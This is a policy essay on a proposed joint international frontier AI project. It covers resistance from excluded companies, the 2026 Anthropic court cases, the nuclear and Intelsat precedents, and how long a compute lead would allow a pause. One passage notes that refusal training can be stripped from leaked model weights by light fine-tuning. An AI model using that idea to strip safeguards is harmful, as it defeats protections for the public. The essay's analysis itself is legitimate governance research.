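An excluded company would do better to argue that closing a leading American laboratory would help China than to ask voters to protect its profits. *AI's economic reckoning* describes Democrats in Congress as divided on a similar question before the midterms. Some favoured a freeze on new data centres, while moderates such as Josh Gottheimer wanted to keep building to stay ahead. Many senior Democrats privately wanted to hold back the text of a frontier AI bill until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. That delay would have left lobbyists with no text to attack, but they will have one if a bill appears in 2027.

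The China argument is strong if China stays outside the project, since Chinese developers could keep training models while American ones stopped. Supporters of the project could answer that pooling American chips and researchers would protect a lead better than spreading them across several companies. If China joined and accepted inspections, the China argument would be much weaker.

Lawmakers don't always oppose limits on AI development. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed a call from AI companies' staff for tools to slow it (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

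### Chip makers, lenders and cloud companies

An excluded company's suppliers would have mixed interests. Nvidia might sell more chips if the project's training runs were three or ten times larger than today's, but one giant customer could bargain much harder over prices than several competing ones. Nvidia's chief executive wants AI development to go ahead at full speed, so the company would probably oppose a ban even if its sales held up. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could lose cloud revenue from excluded companies and gain it from the project.

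Lenders care more about being repaid than about who wins. Suppose the company in the example owes $60 billion. Even if it wins and is worth $500 billion, the lenders get only $60 billion, so they would much prefer certain repayment to a 20% chance of victory. A government could remove their reason to resist by guaranteeing the debt, which would cost less than satisfying the shareholders.

If lenders thought that a company might lose its frontier programme without guaranteed compensation, they would charge it more for loans or stop lending, even before any ban began. Data centres would be left half-built, and construction firms, power companies and local politicians would join the opposition. Governments would therefore have good reason to announce compensation terms at the same time as the project.

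### The staff who asked for a slowdown

Many people inside the AI companies want some kind of limit. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), of which 867 were named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300. Senior executives at competing companies also signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison.

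The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked for the means to slow down, not for a joint project, let alone the closure of their own employers.

Their support also depends on everyone slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may be necessary but can't risk going first. A joint project would solve that problem for the companies inside it, while the others would slow down and get nothing in return. Staff at an excluded company might well feel that they had asked for slower development and had instead been shut out of it.

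The letter would still weaken a company's resistance. Its employees could testify that the danger was real, and a government's lawyers could quote its executives. OpenAI would have a particular problem because, as Constantin reported, Altman and Brockman have written that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. The company would have to argue that it supported limits but not these ones, which is reasonable but harder to explain to a judge than flat opposition.

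### The subscribers' lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

Support for a slowdown has also brought legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

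The plaintiffs think most of the coordination happened on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as a sign that coordination began earlier. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google looks weak. Antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, and four executives praising the same idea in public doesn't prove that they made one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs accept that companies may each slow down on their own or ask Congress and the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims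 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

If its rivals had merged without a law authorizing the merger, an excluded company would have a much better case than a subscriber, because it could point to an actual agreement and to its own closed business. Any joint project that began as a voluntary merger would therefore need some legal protection.

Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them, which it could do through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

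Antitrust guidance from regulators might be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests. It wouldn't be enough for a merger, because private plaintiffs could sue regardless of what regulators had promised. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises, and Congress could write a similar protection for the project. That protection should be narrow, because if it covered everything the member companies did, they could also agree on prices or refuse to supply an outside developer without fear of an antitrust lawsuit.

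### How far judges deferred over Anthropic

Governments would defend a joint project in court on grounds of national security. In 2026, American judges ruled twice on how much weight to give such a defence in cases involving the same company, and reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, then labelled it a supply-chain risk under two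 laws. Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law Hegseth relied on allowed. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that it wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the military was using it, and that Claude was no riskier than other models. Officials had also kept negotiating with the company they portrayed as a saboteur. Lin accepted that judges should defer to the government on security but said this deference isn't "a blank check".

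A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that using Claude was a security risk. The majority held that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions, and that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

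The judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. The appeals court stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. She wrote that in the version for national security users, Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract.

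The two courts also differed on whether to grant a delay, which is very valuable in the bargaining example. Lin suspended the ban in March, and it stayed suspended until her ruling five months later. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other label. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" of financial loss to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. An excluded developer that could keep working for that long would have time for two of the 100-day training runs in the earlier examples.

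The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Commentators are divided too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* takes the opposite side.

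Even if the ruling stands, it offers limited support for a joint project. The government was deciding what the military and its contractors could buy, and Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Lin treated the government's orders as regulation, which deserves less deference than its choices as a customer, and a ban on frontier training would clearly be regulation.

Courts can defer more to Congress than to a cabinet secretary, though. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app's American business or close it, largely accepting the government's view of the security risk. Lawmakers had identified the danger and held hearings. A joint project backed by a specific law and a good record of evidence would be much easier to defend in court than Hegseth's memo was.

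Anthropic also had unusual allies in court, including employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, 149 former judges, and several technology trade associations. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that using security labels in disputes over contract terms threatens other technology companies' ability to sell to the government. Members of a joint project wouldn't share the associations' fear and might support the government instead.

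### The claims a barred company would bring

An excluded company's most valuable legal claim would probably be for compensation under the Takings Clause. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property. If the government seized a company's chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. Whether it would have to pay for banning training is less clear, because the company would still own the chips and could use them to serve customers. Courts would consider how much value the company had lost, whether it could reasonably have expected to continue training, and what kind of action the government had taken. A successful claim usually brings money but leaves the ban in place.

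Under administrative law, the company could argue that no statute authorised the ban, or that officials had ignored the evidence. The first argument would work best against a president who acted without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress hadn't given him the power. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's major claims, which was a similar argument, because the company hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. If a court struck down a ban only because an agency had explained it badly, the agency could issue the same ban again with better reasons.

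The company would also be entitled to notice and a chance to object before a shutdown, except in an emergency. This conflicts with the need to stop the largest training runs on the first day, so a government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was urgent, or offer a quick hearing straight after the shutdown.

Equal treatment is the weakest of the main claims. A company could complain that it was banned while a rival got the contract, but judges generally accept any rational reason for treating businesses differently. Better security at the rival's data centres would probably be enough. The claim would be stronger if officials had publicly attacked the company first, because the company could then argue, as Anthropic did, that they were punishing its speech. A company might also argue that restrictions on publishing its code violate the First Amendment.

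### Blocking, reshaping and delaying

The best chance of blocking a joint project is in the US Senate, before the project exists. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents are enough to stop it. They could include senators from states with large data centres or chip factories, Republicans who distrust international bodies, and Democrats who distrust the contractor. The government could instead use an ordinary law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a later Congress could undo it more easily than a treaty.

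If Congress has approved a project, lawsuits are more likely to delay it or raise its price than to stop it. Congress could shorten the delay by sending all challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, as the TikTok law did. That dispute took less than nine months from the law's signing to the Supreme Court's ruling. In the bargaining example, cutting a two-year suspension to nine months would lower the company's price from $138 billion to $113 billion, a saving far larger than the cost of any court case.

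The US government's win in court didn't settle the TikTok dispute. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 the American business passed to a joint venture in which the Chinese owner kept a minority stake. An excluded AI company could hope for a similar compromise, such as shares in the project, a higher training limit or guaranteed access to the project's model. These seem more realistic aims than defeating the project outright.

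Delaying the ban could still defeat it if the delay lasted until an election. A new president might withdraw from the treaty or decline to enforce the ban, much as Germany's 2010 government extended the lives of nuclear plants that an earlier government had agreed to close. If a company thought this likely, it would keep its researchers together, hold on to its chips and refuse all but the most generous offers until the vote.

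## Two precedents: nuclear energy and satellites

Past cases give a company some reason to wait out a ban. In 1946 the US government barred private firms from owning large nuclear reactors, but in 1954 it allowed them to do so under licence. Intelsat, an organisation of governments, had a near-monopoly on international satellite links from the 1960s until 1988, when an American company launched a rival satellite with the US government's permission.

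### The nuclear authority that never opened

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out how to control atomic weapons. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, led the technical advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. In March the State Department published the resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

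The advisers doubted that inspectors could police nuclear work done by rival countries. They wanted an international authority to do all the "dangerous" work itself and leave the rest to governments and companies. The chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defines work as dangerous if it helps to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine is useless for war without several other plants.

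Safe work included medical tracers, small research reactors and, with some supervision, large power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel. Denatured fuel contains other material that makes it very hard to use in a bomb. The advisers estimated that turning diverted fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons would take two or three years. The authority would also produce electricity while making the fuel, so it would supply about half of all nuclear power, and competing companies could supply the rest.

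The advisers rejected a complete monopoly because its restrictions "would chafe" and might make the whole plan lose support. Allowing work outside the authority would also keep its scientists in touch with everyone else. The advisers warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and that nobody should trust an agency that wasn't qualified to redraw it. This is a decent argument for a joint AI project over a ban like the one MIRI proposes, since a project that trains frontier models itself is more likely to notice when a training limit has become too loose.

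The plan became President Truman's official policy in 1946, although some officials didn't trust the Soviet Union and saw no reason to give up a military advantage, according to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The financier Bernard Baruch proposed a tougher version to the United Nations in June, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the talks ended without an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

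### American companies under the Atomic Energy Acts

While the talks were still going on, Congress created a national monopoly through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in the country. It also made the commission the only legal owner of plants that produced this material, which included most reactors, because reactors make plutonium. The one exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

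Several of the Act's terms would be useful in a law that closed AI companies' frontier programmes:

- Anyone who already owned fissionable material had a right to "just compensation".
- Americans could not get around the ban by taking part in production abroad, directly or indirectly.
- The commission had to hand out enough material for widespread independent research, though never enough to one applicant for a bomb.

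Few companies had much to lose, because there was no civilian nuclear industry yet. Large companies worked for the commission. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections and couldn't subcontract without permission. But they learned to build reactors at public expense, and General Electric and Westinghouse later dominated the commercial market. Smaller firms looked for uranium, which the commission bought at guaranteed prices.

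Congress ended the exclusion with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own reactors under licence. By then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb and were building power reactors, so the monopoly was holding American companies back while other countries went ahead. President Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries, and preferred private power plants to government ones. However, section 52 of the Act kept all the fuel in government ownership. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in August 1964, according to the notes to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile.

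Companies were slow to enter the nuclear industry. Insurers wouldn't cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money for part of any damages. The first full-scale plant built entirely with private money, Dresden in Illinois, opened in 1960. The government kept control of uranium enrichment, which leads most directly to a bomb, until it sold the business in 1998.

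### Intelsat and its consultation rule

The first company Intelsat displaced was AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly. AT&T paid for Telstar, the satellite that carried live television across the Atlantic in July 1962. Via Satellite (2006) reports that the Kennedy administration feared AT&T would extend its monopoly into space, and in 1962 Congress gave international satellites to a new company, Comsat. Comsat then represented the United States in Intelsat. AT&T and other phone companies got half of Comsat's shares and six of its 15 board seats, according to Forethought. AT&T continued to lay undersea cables.

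Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in 1973. *Article XIV*, as reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, required any member that wanted a separate system for international public traffic to first give Intelsat the relevant information and consult it. Intelsat then had six months to judge whether the system would interfere with its satellites or cause it "significant economic harm". Intelsat could only make recommendations, and the agreement exempted systems built solely for national security.

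This was much weaker than a ban. Intelsat approved several regional systems, including Arabsat and a European one, because they would take little or no traffic from it. The US government kept American companies out by refusing to license a competitor. Most other countries had state telephone companies that part-owned Intelsat and often decided who could operate satellite dishes on their territory. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 1996) found that 71% of Intelsat's national representatives were also regulators of this kind.

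Consultation was awkward for a rival even when it succeeded. Companies told GAO they had to show sensitive business plans to an organisation they were about to compete with. An outside developer that asked a joint AI project to approve a large training run would have the same problem.

### PanAmSat

René Anselmo, who ran a Spanish-language television network in the United States, had trouble getting satellite capacity and reasonable rates from Intelsat, especially for the 1982 World Cup, according to Next TV's *The Little Satellite Company That Could*. He decided to launch his own satellite. In March 1983, another start-up, Orion, became the first of several companies to apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. Anselmo's Pan American Satellite, or PanAmSat, applied in May 1984. The Reagan administration had the applications put on hold while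 it decided on a policy, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*.

On 28 November 1984, Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest". He also promised to consult Intelsat about them. The United States' share of Intelsat's votes had fallen from 60.1% at the start to about 24% by then, which may have made it easier to give up Intelsat's monopoly.

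The FCC's 1985 decision, parts of which JAXA reprints, let private satellite systems carry television and companies' internal communications but kept them off the public telephone network to protect Intelsat's main income. In 1987, full-time voice and data circuits brought in 82% of Intelsat's $519 million in revenue and television about 8%, according to Johnson's *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (1988).

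Enforcing the limit depended on customers. A company that linked a private satellite circuit to its office switchboard had to set the switchboard to block calls to the public network, and an executive had to swear to this in writing. Commissioner Quello voted for the decision but doubted that the restrictions would be enough (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, 1985).

PanAmSat didn't need any new technology. It paid $48 million, 60% of the original price, for a satellite that another customer had cancelled, and launched it on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 4 rocket in June 1988. According to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), the company had permission to operate in seven countries but no customers. By 1991 the satellite was nearly full. The US government then removed the limits in steps.

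| Date | What private American systems could carry |
|---|---|
| Before 1985 | Very little international traffic, mainly to neighbouring countries on domestic satellites |
| 1985 | Television and private business networks, with no link to the public telephone network |
| November 1991 | The same, but private lines could connect to the public network |
| 1992 | Intelsat accepted that competition in anything except basic telephone service would not harm it significantly |
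| January 1997 | Ordinary telephone calls as well |

A State Department official told GAO that Intelsat had relaxed its position because of American pressure. PanAmSat had lobbied for years, and its founder, Anselmo, was delighted with the 1991 decision. "In five years, the monopoly ends, period," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Systems to Compete With Intelsat* (1991). PanAmSat's 1989 lawsuit against Comsat for anticompetitive behaviour failed. Judges ruled that Comsat was immune when it acted as Intelsat's American member, and in 1996 a court threw out the rest of the case for lack of evidence.

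By the time PanAmSat could carry ordinary calls, undersea cables had already taken much of the market. Fibre-optic cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, and callers preferred them because geostationary satellites add a delay of about half a second. Intelsat's rules covered only satellites, so they did not restrict the spread of cables.

Intelsat's managers also came to think that more than 100 governments made decisions too slowly for a competitive market. Intelsat chose to privatise in 1999, the US Congress passed a law in 2000 setting conditions, and on 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The new company bought PanAmSat in 2006.

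When Intelsat became a private company, a small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to make sure it still served poor and remote countries. ITSO depends on Intelsat for its funding, and ITSO (2026) reports concerns that Intelsat has given it too little to do the job. Some designs for a joint AI project are explicitly temporary. Their members would need to decide beforehand who would pay for a watchdog once the project became a business.

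### How close the comparison is

Neither precedent can show whether a joint AI project would last, because no group of governments has ever run a monopoly on a technology that was both very dangerous and very profitable. The international nuclear authority was never created, the 1946 Act was one country's law, and Intelsat's satellites weren't dangerous. The monopolies under the Act and Intelsat also began before there was much private industry to shut down. The excluded firms eventually got in both times, but two cases are too few to show how often that happens.

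They are still useful for working out what would put pressure on a joint project.

| | Nuclear energy | Satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoints | Uranium, enrichment plants, large reactors | Orbital positions, permission from each country served | Advanced chips, large data centres |
| Speed of outside progress | Soviet bomb four years after the American one | First private rival 24 years after Intelsat began | Open models trail closed ones by months |
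| Commercial demand | Weak in 1946 | Strong, first in television | Enormous |
| Damage one defector could do | Nuclear war | Lost revenue for Intelsat | Disputed |

AI chips are a fairly good chokepoint for large training runs, but they are less useful once a model exists, because anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost, while every new bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest thing AI has to denatured fuel is a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the denaturant would have taken a complex plant and a lot of scientific skill, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Officials would therefore have to rely much more on controlling training and publication than the 1946 advisers did on controlling reactors.

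Outsiders can also progress much faster in AI than they could in nuclear energy. American companies waited eight years for the right to own a reactor. If better algorithms tripled the value of compute each year, an outsider training at a fixed compute limit would have about 6,600 times (3^8) its initial effective compute after eight years.

The competition that hurt Intelsat most came from fibre-optic cables, which its rules did not cover. A limit on training compute could fail similarly if developers reached the same capability by other means, such as letting a trained model work much longer on each problem.

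Demand helped end the satellite monopoly but did much less in nuclear energy, where companies hesitated to build even after they were allowed to. AI looks far more like satellites. Intelsat's 1987 revenue would be roughly $1.5 billion in today's money, and America's biggest technology companies are spending more than 400 times that in 2026. Excluded AI companies would have hundreds of millions of users from the first day, while Anselmo launched with no customers.

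The United States did more than any other country to create Intelsat's monopoly and later to end it. A joint AI project could lose its monopoly in the same way. Under the plan named after Intelsat, American votes alone would probably be enough to approve an excluded company's large training run. A future president who wanted more competition, or who had friends at an excluded company, might not need to leave the treaty. Requiring two-thirds of the votes for such approvals would make this harder.

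How much that would matter depends on the damage one outsider could do. Washington could tolerate PanAmSat because the worst it could do was take business from Intelsat. In nuclear energy, the government allowed private ownership first where a rogue company was least dangerous, starting with reactors in 1954, then fuel in 1964 and enrichment only in 1998. A joint AI project couldn't easily divide its field like this, because the same general model can do both harmless and dangerous work. If its members thought a single rival superintelligence could be fatal, they would have to restrict every large training run as tightly as Congress restricted enrichment. If they mainly feared losing customers, limits like those placed on PanAmSat would probably be enough.

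## Does the capability left outside defeat the project's purpose?

Whatever limits governments chose, excluded companies would keep some ability to train, copy and publish AI models. Somebody who doubts the whole idea of a joint project could argue as follows:

1. Governments would create the project mainly to end competition between AI developers.
2. Competition ends only if no outside developer can threaten the project's lead.
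3. Outside developers would keep enough capability to threaten it.
4. So the project would fail at its main purpose.

This is a serious objection, but people use the word "competition" for three quite different things.

### Race, market and danger

The race to the frontier is the contest to build the most capable model. The market for AI products is the business of selling chatbots, coding tools and the like. Dangerous abilities spread as more people gain access to a model that writes cyberattacks or helps make a virus.

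A company can compete for customers without racing to build more capable AI. A firm that sells a legal assistant built on an old open-weight model takes customers from the project, but it gives the project's managers no reason to rush the next training run unless they need the lost revenue to pay for it.

Dangerous abilities can also spread without a race. Epoch AI points out that soon after leading models can help novices develop bioweapons, better algorithms could let novices train such models themselves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms also make open models about three times more efficient to run each year.

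The objection is therefore right about dangerous abilities, since a project couldn't stop them spreading just by being ahead. It is mostly irrelevant to the market, which the project doesn't need to close. The remaining question is whether it holds for the race.

### Does the race have to end?

A joint project has purposes besides ending the race. Forethought's MacAskill thinks most of the gains come from a monopoly on developing AGI and a structure that keeps the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Shared votes and kill switches help prevent dictatorship, but they would protect people much less if someone outside the project had a better model, so this purpose also depends partly on the project keeping its lead.

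MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly, which would let the developer slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself and hold back especially dangerous uses. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The race resumes only if the project's managers want to pause for longer than outsiders need to catch up, so it can end even if someone could still threaten the project's lead.

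### How long the project could pause

Suppose the project trains a model with P FLOP and then stops. Outsiders may use at most L FLOP, and better algorithms and data make each FLOP *a* times as valuable every year. By the effective-compute formula, the best legal model after t years is equivalent to one trained with L × a^t FLOP when the pause began. Outsiders draw level when L × a^t = P, which takes

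T = ln(P/L) / ln a years.

If the project uses ten times the outsiders' limit, T is 2.30/1.10 ≈ 2.1 years when *a* is 3 and one year when *a* is 10.

| Yearly gain (*a*) | Project has 3 times the limit | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.3 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |
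| 60 | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Going from ten times the limit to a hundred times takes ten times as much computing but only doubles the pause. MacAskill doubts that governments would easily put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion, so a very long lead may not be feasible.

The managers could lengthen the pause by lowering the limit. If they divided it by 3 every year while *a* was 10, outsiders' effective compute would grow by a factor of only 10/3 a year, and a tenfold advantage would last 1.9 years instead of one.

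The project could also rebuild its lead between pauses. Suppose its training compute grows fivefold a year when it is working, as frontier compute has done since 2020, and the outsiders' limit stays fixed. Better algorithms help both sides, so the project's advantage grows fivefold a year. Each year of work then allows ln 5 / ln *a* years of pausing, or about 18 months if *a* is 3 and eight months if *a* is 10. The project couldn't keep this up for long, because the training runs would become enormously expensive.

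### How fast outsiders might improve

The usual estimate of a threefold efficiency gain per year comes from studies of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold compute advantage is 3.3 halvings, so it would last about 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months across that interval.

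MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much faster rate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the compute needed at each level fell. The gain is about 60 times a year when the levels are weighted by judgement, and the median is 16 times a year. The forecast for the following year is 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

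This is closer to what matters in a pause, because outsiders would be trying to reach a level somebody had already reached. But the followers in that period could learn from leaders who sold access to their models. Epoch AI thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, including text that stronger models wrote. It cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If the project sold only an older model and published little, *a* would probably fall.

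At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. That figure is too low for outsiders, who could certainly improve their data.

A cap may also slow outsiders by keeping them from benefiting from methods that help only above their limit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods that help in large runs can even hurt in small ones. This restriction would matter more with a limit of 10^24 FLOP than with 10^27, where outsiders could use nearly every method that has worked so far.

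*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the small American start-up Magic, describes a model that predicts unseen text about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro did after pretraining, but was trained with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. The run took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $0.5 million. The MAGIC proposal would allow a run of this size, while the MIRI draft would require approval. The start-up then used ten times as much compute to train a model that predicted text better than any open model.

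Some of this advantage disappears in use. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 31% of a set of competition maths problems and the larger one 72%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them. Magic says the others presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so a better-funded outsider might close much of this gap. The fiftyfold gain is also relative to DeepSeek. The gain over the best American companies is unknown, because nobody outside them can measure their pretraining efficiency. Still, the result shows that one outsider can gain a lot from algorithms alone.

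I would not pick one figure from this range, and neither should the managers. If they believed *a* was somewhere between 3 and 60, their tenfold advantage could last anywhere from seven to 25 months. Cautious managers would plan for seven, so uncertainty alone would make them hurry. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by recording how good each licensed model was and how much compute it took.

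### Where the formula breaks down

The formula starts every outsider at the legal limit, but a barred company may still have a model it trained before the ban. If OpenAI kept its best weights, the project would have no lead over OpenAI until it finished a larger training run. A thief who stole the project's weights would end its lead immediately. MacAskill would give the founders encrypted pieces of the weights that only two-thirds of them acting together could unlock, but this would mostly protect members from one another.

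A low legal limit on training compute protects the project's lead only as far as inspectors can find hidden chips. Under Plan A, a proposed US–China deal, American officials would know that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites they could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If China had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, up to 75,000 could be hidden, enough to do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the project had trained a model with 10^28 FLOP and the legal limit was 10^24, then with *a* at 3 its lead would last 8.4 years over developers who obeyed the limit, but 3.3 years over a hidden site with all 75,000 chips.

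A country that refuses to join has no limit at all, and its compute can grow. If it grows by a factor g each year, the formula becomes

T = ln(P/L) / ln(a × g),

where L is now the size of the country's largest run when the pause begins. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage over China at about nine times the compute. If the largest runs differ by the same ratio and g is 5, China would catch up in about ten months with *a* at 3 and seven with *a* at 10. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would buy about six months, so the formula gives a believable answer here.

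Parrack is less worried about rivals catching up, because as AI does more of the research, extra chips increasingly act as extra researchers. A leader with more chips could then quickly regain lost ground, and a joint project would be well placed to do so if it held most of its members' chips. This advantage would not help if an outsider reached a decisive ability, such as fully automated AI research, while the project was still paused.

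AI-run research could also raise *a*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, though such a shortage could still come later. Doubling the speed halves T, so a 25-month lead would shrink to about 13 months. MacAskill mentions an extreme case in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If outsiders managed that too, a tenfold advantage would last about ten weeks.

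Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI that don't rely on deep learning and might need far less compute. A limit based on FLOP would hardly restrict such approaches.

### How much time is enough

Whether a lead of one or two years is worth having depends on how long it would take to make AI safe, and people disagree about this more than about how to calculate the lead.

| Who | Time that would be useful | Would a tenfold advantage provide it? |
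|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | A few months at a time | Yes, unless AI is improving extremely fast |
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Yes if *a* is 3, only just if *a* is 10 |
| Lifland | Many years | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly decades | No |

Amodei writes about slower development in general and doesn't propose a joint project. He says an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and wants an international slowdown.

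A pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, delays them by a median of only two or three days. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. A joint project that stopped training but let its staff keep improving the algorithms might similarly cause very little delay.

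*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a simple slowdown can use up a lead while unused chips accumulate, which makes progress faster and more dangerous when it resumes. It still says a simple slowdown is probably better than none. This is a reason for a joint project to agree beforehand on what to do with chips that arrive during a pause.

The research ban that Scher and colleagues want would bring *a* close to 1 and make T very long. They would also stop the project, because they think nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so it wouldn't be safe even if an international body built it.

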